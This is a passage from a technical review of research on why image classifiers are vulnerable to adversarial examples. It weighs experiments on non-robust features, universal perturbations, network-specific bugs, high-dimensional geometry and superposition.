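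As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's answer, so they should add little evidence for the target class. After fixed relabelling, the new network matched the true CIFAR-10 labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, because it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. With perturbations from a standard network, it matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted ones 16.2%, which shows that it learned mostly from the faint pattern when that pattern conflicted with the visible object.

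To study transfer, they also trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50, using fixed relabelling. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, but architectures that resemble ResNet-50 might learn more from the images and be fooled more often for other reasons.

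### Leakage of robust features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that random relabelling doesn't fully prevent a network from learning from robust features. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly toward the target class. Once random labels have removed every other link between that feature and the label, a new network can learn from the shift.

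The two-pixel example shows that a blind spot can pass the test under random relabelling. A perturbation of length 0.2 toward "dog" raises the second pixel by about 0.2 and the first by about 0.02. With random labels, this increase is the first pixel's only connection to the label, so a new linear classifier gives the first pixel a small weight of the correct sign. Real photographs have nothing in the second pixel, so that small weight determines every prediction and accuracy is 100%.

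Goh measured leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier whose robustness he could verify exactly. The model scored 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on leakage, since the robust features of a deep network might recover more.

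After fixed relabelling, the robust features did worse than chance, as expected if they point to the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted Goh's concern about random relabelling and said it was one of their main reasons for including the fixed version. The 43.7% figure is therefore more reliable, and the 63.3% figure probably overstates what non-robust features contribute.

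### Rebuilding the training images

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. To rebuild each image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until its activations in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the logits matched those of the original. They gave the rebuilt image the original's label. It should contain the features the robust network uses and little else that predicts the label. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and under PGD attacks of two $\ell_2$ lengths.

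| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a moderately robust classifier, so the usual loss, optimiser and architecture don't make a classifier this fragile on every dataset. But rebuilding the images requires an adversarially trained network, so the procedure doesn't avoid adversarial training.

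Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5 was 19.5% with random flipping and cropping during training and 8.2% without it. The gain in robustness is real but small, and it depends on details unrelated to which features the images contain.

### The same experiment with universal perturbations

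All the perturbations so far were image-specific. Park and colleagues repeated the random-relabelling experiment with universal perturbations. They used ResNet-18 networks and a ten-class ImageNet subset in which each class, such as bird, truck or fungus, combines six of the original classes. The classes are balanced, so chance accuracy is 10%.

A universal perturbation doesn't move every photograph to the target class, so Park and colleagues kept only the images where it did and reduced the image-specific training set to the same size. They report the best test accuracy from a range of training settings, shown here in per cent.

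| Dataset and norm bound | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, $\ell_2$ length 6 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| Ten-class ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 78.7 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ length 1 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

The new network learned only a little from universal perturbations. Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with random features can exceed 30% accuracy when only its final layer is trained.

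They then varied the number of images that shared a perturbation, from one (an image-specific perturbation) to 256.

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on untouched photographs (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

The differences between 2, 4 and 8 images are probably noise, but the overall decline is large. Perturbation length does not fully explain it. Two images sharing a perturbation each get only half of its permitted length, but when Park and colleagues computed image-specific perturbations of half the length, accuracy was 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs. Sharing must change the kind of pattern the optimisation finds. Making the images more alike helped little. Accuracy was 23.9% when they all came from one class and 27.1% when they came from a single original ImageNet class, such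 as one breed of terrier.

Universal perturbations also transferred less well than image-specific ones. Park and colleagues computed both kinds on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, counting only images that had fooled the first network. For every target class, the image-specific perturbations moved more images to that class. This agrees with the earlier sea lion experiments, in which universal perturbations changed other networks' answers but almost never to "sea lion".

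Leakage could explain part of even the weak result. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, Park and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the relabelled images using features from existing networks. Accuracy was 36.9% with a standard network's features and 22.3% with a robust network's. With fixed relabelling, which makes robust features predict the wrong label, accuracy was 19.1%. That is still above chance, so leakage isn't the whole explanation, but the remaining signal is small.

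Another check provides evidence against leakage. As Park and colleagues amplified a universal perturbation aimed at "bird", a standard network responded more strongly, but a robust network didn't respond at any strength they tried. If the pattern had been a faint copy of something the robust network recognises, amplifying it should eventually have made that network respond.

### The patterns that look most like their class

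When magnified, image-specific perturbations look like noise, while universal ones contain recognisable fragments, including bird heads, car outlines and mushrooms. To see whether the network uses these fragments, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from each pattern, scaled them to the same length where necessary and measured each patch's attack success rate. The most successful patches looked most like the target class.

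Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas shifting an image-specific perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to 10%, the level of chance. The difference arises because a universal perturbation has to work on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. If the network treats the two alike, shifting the perturbation instead of the photograph should work too.

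The training results show that the perturbations that look most meaningful, such as the one with a bird's head, carry the least information that generalises to real photographs, although anyone shown both kinds would expect the opposite.

Part of the explanation may be that many predictive cues work only in combination with one particular image, so a universal perturbation can't use them. In a two-class linear classifier, the most effective perturbation toward a class is the same for every image, so the two training sets would be identical. The gap between 74.5% and 23.2% therefore depends on how networks depart from linear behaviour.

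The 23.2% figure may also understate the information in universal perturbations. Their training set repeats a limited number of similar patterns, so a new network could memorise those patterns without learning anything about birds in general. Park and colleagues tested this by using more patterns and encouraging variety, and accuracy rose only slightly. However, the patterns for a given class still looked much alike, so the test was inconclusive.

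Any argument that goes directly from universal perturbations to the ImageNet objective works only if training rewarded the fixed pattern because it predicts labels. The evidence for this is good for image-specific perturbations but weak for universal ones.

A bird's head is good evidence of a bird, so a detector that responds to one is useful, but its strong response to a head too faint for a person to notice may not be. If so, the detector raised the classifier's benchmark score without its excessive sensitivity lowering the score, and ImageNet-style training and a defect in the classifier would each explain part of the same perturbation.

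The resemblance to real objects may not be general either. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found no recognisable content in the universal perturbations of networks trained on ImageNet and then on another task, and took this as a sign that those networks preferred non-robust features.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations at all

Engstrom and colleagues also answered an objection from Eric Wallace, who suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can work even when the training images look nothing like the test images.

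For a linear classifier, it is easy to see how a perturbation transmits a copy. Suppose the old classifier has weights $w$, and the attacker moves each image a distance $\varepsilon$ toward a random label $t = \pm 1$ by adding $\varepsilon t w / \lVert w \rVert_2$. The original image is unrelated to $t$, so its contribution averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,t\,x_{\text{new}}\,] = \varepsilon \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

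After one gradient step from zero, the new classifier's weights are proportional to this average, so it makes exactly the same decisions as the old classifier. It inherits the old classifier's robust features, non-robust features and blind spots. Its high accuracy would only show that the old classifier was accurate.

Fixed relabelling makes copying harder. With two classes, each image gets the opposite label, and the average becomes

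$$\mathbb{E}[\,t\,x_{\text{new}}\,] = \varepsilon \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert_2} - \mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\,y\,x\,].$$

Because of the term $-\mu$, the new classifier learns to treat the ordinary evidence for a class as evidence against it. For the classifier to predict real labels, the perturbation has to outweigh this effect with evidence that also occurs in real photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiments work across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights directly. If it copies features instead, they argue, that is their hypothesis, because copying features that were useless on real photographs would produce a network that was useless on them too. This reply is convincing for fixed relabelling but not for random relabelling, where the new network's accuracy may come from traces of robust features.

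*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that on simple normally distributed data, a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when a strong attacker has left its training data almost entirely mislabelled. This property doesn't hold for CIFAR-10 images, so linear theory is only a partial explanation. A full explanation has to account for what real networks learn from real photographs, including the sharp drop when images share a perturbation.

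### Useful only to supervised classifiers?

Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help a supervised classifier but deny that this makes them real features. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that the network associates the mark with the class. On their definition, a truly useful feature should help under several training methods, so they compared supervised training with three methods that don't use labels:

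- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a photograph.
- Diffusion training has it remove noise that someone has added.

They trained a network on the images rebuilt by the procedure described above, not on the relabelled images. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs and tested it on untouched photographs. Finally, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on the original images.

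On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for images rebuilt with a robust network and 0.307 for those rebuilt with a standard one. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the standard network's images gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised training and 0.141 under diffusion training. The robust network's images gave 0.880 under supervised training and 0.861 under diffusion training.

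Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning, but 18.7% under supervised training and 10.1% under masked image modelling. Each method seems to rely partly on faint patterns of its own.

The transfer results are consistent with this. Perturbations transferred well between different architectures trained with supervision but poorly between training methods, even when both models used ResNet-50. However, the poor transfer depends partly on how the attack works. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified attack that pushed the network's output away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%.

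The comparison between the two kinds of rebuilt image isn't quite fair. Images rebuilt with a standard network still look mostly like the random photographs they started from, so the visible object usually doesn't match the label. A method that never sees labels will probably learn the visible object and ignore the faint pattern. The same method does well on images rebuilt with a robust network because they look more like the class on their label.

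The backdoor analogy also fails for the test images, because a backdoor mark doesn't appear in untouched photographs and learning it can't help to classify them. Non-robust features do help, even if only supervised training makes good use of them.

These results are therefore consistent with the claim that the features predict labels, but they show that whether a network relies on those features also depends on the training method. That is close to the mismatch explanation's claim about the objective. It also counts against the stronger claim that any good learner trained on the data would have to use these patterns.

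### Later work

Recent studies have mostly refined the distinction between features and errors. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of useful non-robust features to medical images, including organ scans. This suggests that non-robust features aren't peculiar to web photographs or to ImageNet's labelling.

A feature can predict labels on average and still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones. It attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks even without an attack. If so, these photographs would be naturally occurring counterparts of the rare cases in the weak-feature example, except that here the robust features indicate the correct label and the non-robust features indicate a wrong one.

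Other work attributes adversarial vulnerability more to the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If this overlap is the cause, a perturbation could activate a useful feature through a combination of pixels that does not itself predict any label.

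Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations from which a new network learns almost nothing about real labels. This doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who never claimed that every perturbation works through useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accordingly separates perturbed images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which cross a decision boundary without adding or removing any feature of the data. The relabelling experiments measure the average effect of a whole training set, so a network could score well even if many of the images were bugs.

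## The case for blind spots in the network itself

Two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same patterns that predict the labels, so a perturbation that uses such a pattern should often fool both. The clearest kind of blind spot would be an error that one network makes and another network trained the same way doesn't. Nakkiran found a way to produce such errors on demand.

Ordinary targeted PGD doesn't isolate them. When it moves a picture of a dog toward "plane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and that blue is real evidence. Nakkiran therefore trained ten more copies of the attacked network $f$ from different random starts, and searched for the perturbation that minimises

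$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

The loss on $f$ falls as its confidence in the target class $t$ increases, while the average loss over the copies $f_i$ rises if their confidence in the true class $y$ drops. Adding blue would push all eleven networks toward "plane", so the search avoids it and keeps changes that affect only $f$.

He tested the perturbations on a ResNet-18 that he had not used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment, in which a network trains on perturbed CIFAR-10 images labelled as the next class. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show how often the network trained on relabelled images gave untouched photographs their true labels and how often it gave them the shifted ones.

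| Perturbation | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, $\ell_2$ length 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The search found a perturbation of this kind for nearly every image. The figures of 2.5% and 2.8% slightly understate the useful signal in the perturbations, because the term for the ten copies also rewards adding evidence for the true class, which then appears under the wrong label. The main result still holds. The attacked network labels the image "plane" while its copies still label it "dog", so the cause must be something peculiar to that network.

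In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford, Amol Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment. They also tested how delicate these perturbations are by putting the perturbed images through the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Images made with ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the original photograph's label 85.7% of the time.

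A pattern that stops working when the image rotates by two degrees is unlikely to work on a different photograph, so defects of this sort should make a network vulnerable to image-specific perturbations. A defect confined to one network could in principle let a single perturbation work across many images, like the leftover weight in the linear classifier described earlier, but neither study tested for this.

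### How often ordinary attacks use bugs

Nakkiran's method searches for private defects, so it can't show how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues set out to measure this. To identify adversarial bugs, which leave the features of the data unchanged, they train four more copies of the attacked network and average the copies' output probabilities, which gives a function $\tilde f$. They then compute

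$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $JS$ is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and those of the target class. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing a dog with a real plane would, while a value near 0 means that it barely changed it, which marks the image as a bug.

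The table gives the percentage of successful PGD attacks with a value below 0.10. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Norm bound (levels) | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – | – |
| 3 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – | 34.7 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 | 10.3 |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5 | 1.2 |
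| 32 | – | – | 3.5 | – |

Most successful attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a perturbation bound of one level, but almost none were at eight. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than features do, and that gradient-based attacks favour features when the bound is large enough to allow them. The percentages cover only successful attacks. The adversarially trained network still classified 78.8% of images correctly at five levels, so its 42.8% is a share of relatively few attacks.

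These figures reflect the attack more than the network. With perturbations of up to eight levels, PGD hardly ever produced a bug, but Nakkiran produced one for nearly every image under the same bound, on a similar network. The bugs still exist at larger perturbation sizes, but PGD usually finds other ways to fool the network.

Sharpness-aware minimisation gives the best evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses. This training method looks for constants that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly. It cut the share of bugs at one level from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average $\ell_2$ length needed to manipulate the features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61. Earlier work cited by Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training improved robustness to small perturbations without lowering ordinary accuracy. Part of the vulnerability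 therefore behaves as the blind-spot explanation predicts, since a better training method can reduce it without sacrificing accuracy.

The measure is valid only if anything the copies react to is a feature of the data. All five networks have the same architecture, optimiser and training images, so a defect they share would also count as a feature. The percentages therefore support claims only about defects the networks don't share, and the true share of blind spots could be higher.

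### Fragility from wrong labels

To show where a defect might come from, Nakkiran built a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and either all white ($+1$ in every pixel) or all black ($-1$). He adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gives 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can tell white from black even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

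Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost all test images. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The network learns the real difference between the classes early. Later it has to memorise the mislabelled images, and only pixel noise distinguishes a white image labelled "black" from the correctly labelled white images around it. The learned function has to change very steeply to give such similar images opposite labels, and an attacker can exploit this steepness wherever it occurs.

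This is a blind spot in the full sense, because neither the noise nor the wrong labels carry over to new images. Memorising them lowered the training loss, so a defender of the mismatch explanation could blame the objective. But the memorising didn't involve learning any pattern that helps on the test set, and the robust network after one pass would have scored at least as well on that set.

Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels incorrect, which is close to the rate in this example. The two cases have little else in common, since photographs offer many ways to tell a mislabelled image from its neighbours, and a network that doesn't memorise its wrong labels avoids the problem. Under this mechanism, perturbations should be specific to each image, because the steep places form around the noise of individual training images. Nakkiran doesn't report whether one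 fixed pattern would also work.

### Nearly perfect accuracy with the wrong boundary

A network can also learn a wrong boundary from data with no label errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network on 50 million points from the concentric spheres mentioned earlier, which had radii of 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 20 million new points.

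They then ran PGD along the surface of the sphere, so that every point it reached still belonged to the original class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The simpler network described earlier, with an ellipsoid as its boundary, shows how this can happen. Its units square their inputs, and the boundary is

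$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, most of them did not. The text of the paper counts 325 wrong values and a caption counts 394, with estimated error rates of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-11}$ respectively.

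Suppose that half of the 500 values are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all of them are wrong. The squared length of a random point on the inner sphere is spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8, the average of the two values, with a standard deviation of 0.019. That is more than ten standard deviations below 1, so the network classifies the point correctly. On the outer sphere the sum is about 1.35, which is also on the correct side of 1. The errors cancel on any point that random sampling is likely to produce.

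An attacker can undo the cancellation by enlarging a point's coordinates along the 1.1 axes and shrinking the others until the sum reaches 1. From a typical inner point, this takes a move of length 0.36 along the sphere, compared with a distance of about 1.41 between two random points.

The move depends on the point because it enlarges coordinates whose signs vary between points. In this example, adding any single fixed vector of length 0.36 would make the classifier mislabel fewer than a tenth of the inner points. The spheres therefore explain image-specific perturbations much better than universal ones.

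Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier on this data. If the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach to within about 0.10 of the equator. Most points are therefore about 0.10 from an error, even in this best case. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to the limit, which suggests that architecture made little difference.

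This makes vulnerability inevitable only if errors are inevitable, and on the spheres they aren't. The squaring network learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors, natural or adversarial, even with a modest sample. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the ReLU network's boundary overfitted locally. Any such overfitting had little effect on the average loss, which Gilmer and colleagues measured at below $10^{-9}$ on new points.

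Training could even introduce errors into a perfect boundary. When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from values that made no errors, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. The average loss on test points kept falling while the worst loss rose. Cross-entropy can still be lowered by raising confidence after every answer is right, and here training made the network more confident on typical points by making it less accurate on extremely rare ones. Neither explanation fits these errors well, because they correspond to nothing predictive, yet the training objective pushed the network toward them.

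The limit doesn't carry over to real images. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. High dimension therefore didn't rule out a classifier about five times as robust at a similar error rate, so something else must explain why training didn't find one. More general theorems don't establish such a limit for real images either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes one proof that adversarial examples are inevitable when each class spreads widely enough through the space, and another that they are avoidable when the classes are sufficiently localised. The second result seems more relevant because photographs of one kind of object fill very little of the space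 of possible images.

### Features that share neurons

The spheres involve only one property, distance from the centre. A classifier of photographs often needs more features than it has neurons, so it has to store them in superposition. If each feature is a direction $v_i$ in the network's internal activations and has strength $a_i$, then reading feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

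The sum is interference from the other features. It is small on ordinary images, where most features are absent, but an attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features in the right combination.

Suppose 100 features of equal length are spread as evenly as possible over 20 neurons, so that each overlaps every other by about 0.2. If an attacker targets one feature and applies a perturbation of length 1 to it alone, its reading rises by 1. If the attacker instead divides the same length among all 100 features, in proportion to their overlap with the target, the reading rises by $\sqrt{100/20} \approx 2.2$. With 100 neurons and no overlap, dividing the perturbation would give no extra gain.

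In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how many features occurred at once, since a network packs features together more tightly when few do. As superposition increased, the networks became more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. They also tested whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features stored per unit, and an adversarially trained network had about half as much interference as a standard one.

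Vulnerability didn't always rise with superposition. It dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that vulnerability depends on how the features overlap as well as how much.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from full-sized classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows how to vary superposition directly in them. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also increased the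 average number of active features in the last block from 126 to 351.

Both results fit the theory, but both could have other explanations. Adversarial training might make activations simpler for other reasons, and almost any strong attack could produce activations that the dictionary describes badly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that nobody has tested this way of estimating superposition for possible confounds.

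In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition and found it false. They estimated the number of features from how evenly an autoencoder's total activation was divided among its dictionary entries. Adversarial training increased the count up to twofold on two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in the deep layers rose up to fourfold.

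Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and that a network without it has to discard features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes plausibly leave less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's. Bereska and colleagues' result does show that a network can become more robust while its superposition increases. Their feature count depends on the quality of the autoencoder, as they acknowledge.

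The clearest prediction about universal perturbations comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They studied a linear network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer with weights $W_e$ and then reads off each class $c$ with weights $w_c$. The most effective push from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

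The image doesn't appear in this formula, so one pattern works for every image of class $j$. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted pattern. With a layer wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Superposition therefore predicts patterns that work across images, at least where the network is close to linear. It explains their appearance less well. Gorton and Lewis expect an attack to look like noise because it combines many unrelated features, and image-specific perturbations do look like noise. But the universal perturbations of Park and colleagues contained bird heads and mushrooms, which are related to the target class.

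Stevinson and colleagues also looked for the predicted structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When they narrowed the final layer to two units, the overlaps between classes predicted which other logits an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 0.79 without any narrowing, apparently because the network then used only about six dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

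An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers, so its classes must overlap. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has the same 512 numbers for only ten classes, yet such networks are still extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. If superposition is responsible there, the overlapping features must be in earlier layers, where they are harder to identify.

Superposition improves a network's accuracy by letting it store more features, but it also makes those features interfere with one another. The interference is a defect because it does not itself help the network classify images. If it causes adversarial vulnerability, removing the vulnerability would lower the accuracy of a network of fixed size, as the mismatch explanation also predicts. A larger network might avoid the loss.

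### The argument from transfer

The main objection to the blind-spot explanation is that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two random directions in the space of 224-pixel colour images have a cosine similarity of about 0.003, so defects that arose independently in two networks would almost never point the same way. Yet in Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD made a network the attacker had never used assign 52.1% or 82.5% of images to one chosen class. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer even between networks trained on different sets of images, which also rules out memorised labels as its source. Every universal perturbation in the 2016 experiments changed at least 39% of every other network's answers.

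Ilyas and colleagues had found that the architectures that learned most from a set of perturbed images were also the ones those perturbations fooled most often. They pointed out that Nakkiran's results fit the same trend, since the perturbations hardly transferred and a new network learned nothing useful from them. If transfer and useful information rise and fall together, the natural explanation is that useful features cause the transfer.

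Defenders of the blind-spot explanation can reply that networks may share defects because most are stacks of nearly linear units and nearly all are trained by gradient descent. Two theoretical papers make this argument precise for two-layer ReLU networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies datasets on which gradient training produces a fragile network, even though a robust network could also classify the training data correctly. A single perturbation then works on every example in the dataset. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to a perturbation that changes only in sign from one input to another and that works on every two-layer network the training might reach. A bias in the optimiser can therefore produce perturbations that work across inputs and transfer between networks.

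Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 1,000 images of equal length $r$, all perpendicular to one another, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. Gradient descent from zero leads to weights proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which classify every image correctly. Subtracting a small multiple of this vector moves every positive image toward the boundary, and adding it does the same for every negative one. The distance to the boundary is only $r/\sqrt{1000}$, about 3% of an image's length. A classifier that compared each input with the nearest training image could tolerate a change of about 71%, half the distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ between perpendicular images.

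The fragile direction in this example is meaningful, since it is a sum of labelled images. The defect is that the classifier lets traces of 1,000 different images outweigh the one image that is plainly present. A new network could learn something from such a perturbation, and the perturbation would transfer, even though a robust classifier wouldn't need that direction. Transfer and successful relabelling together therefore can't prove that an accurate classifier must be fragile.

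Superposition can also give different networks the same defects. Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks and varied how often different features occurred together in the training data. Without correlations, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlated pairs of features raised the figure to 33%, and a pattern of correlations across all the classes raised it to 98%. The data determined which features interfered, although the interference itself was not evidence for any class. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' original suggestion that the structure of the blind spots depends on the data.

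A shared architecture can't fully answer the objection, because patterns computed on vision transformers also fool convolutional networks on 40% to 55% of images. The theorems cover only two-layer networks and particular kinds of data, and nobody has shown that the same bias explains transfer between ImageNet classifiers. The objection holds for defects that arise by chance in one network, but it is much weaker for defects that come from the optimiser or the statistics of the training images.

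Universal perturbations look more like shared defects than image-specific ones do. They change many of other networks' answers, yet a new network trained on them learns little about real photographs, which departs from the trend Ilyas and colleagues describe. The transfer is also weaker, because it seldom produces the intended class. Some of it may occur only because the perturbation's texture obscures the photograph for any network, as Perlin noise does.

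## What happens when the training task, data or loss changes

Nearly all the classifiers compared so far were trained to minimize cross-entropy loss on photographs with one label each. To find out whether this objective makes them vulnerable, researchers have to change it. The vulnerability might disappear, so that no perturbation within the same norm bound works, or it might stay much the same. It might also change form, so that the old perturbations fail but larger ones, or ones of a different type, still succeed.

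The mismatch explanation can be read narrowly, as the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from ImageNet itself, with its 1,000 classes and single labels, or broadly, as the claim that it comes from any training that rewards only accuracy. If networks that never learned ImageNet's labels are also vulnerable, that counts against the narrow reading but not the broad one.

### Labelling every pixel

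A segmentation network labels every pixel with a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, so it has to locate things as well as name them. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen attacked one trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of urban driving scenes. Adding a single pattern that changed pixels by about 20 brightness levels made the network produce the labels of one preselected street scene for photographs of other streets, with 95% of pixels matching. When the pattern only had to cause errors, 8.5 levels were enough to make 95% of the pixel labels wrong. They also cite earlier attacks on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects.

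The vulnerability therefore persists when a network has to label each pixel instead of the whole photograph. This is only weak evidence against the narrow version, because many segmentation networks are first trained on ImageNet. It isn't evidence against the broad version, because the loss still rewards only the correct class at each pixel.

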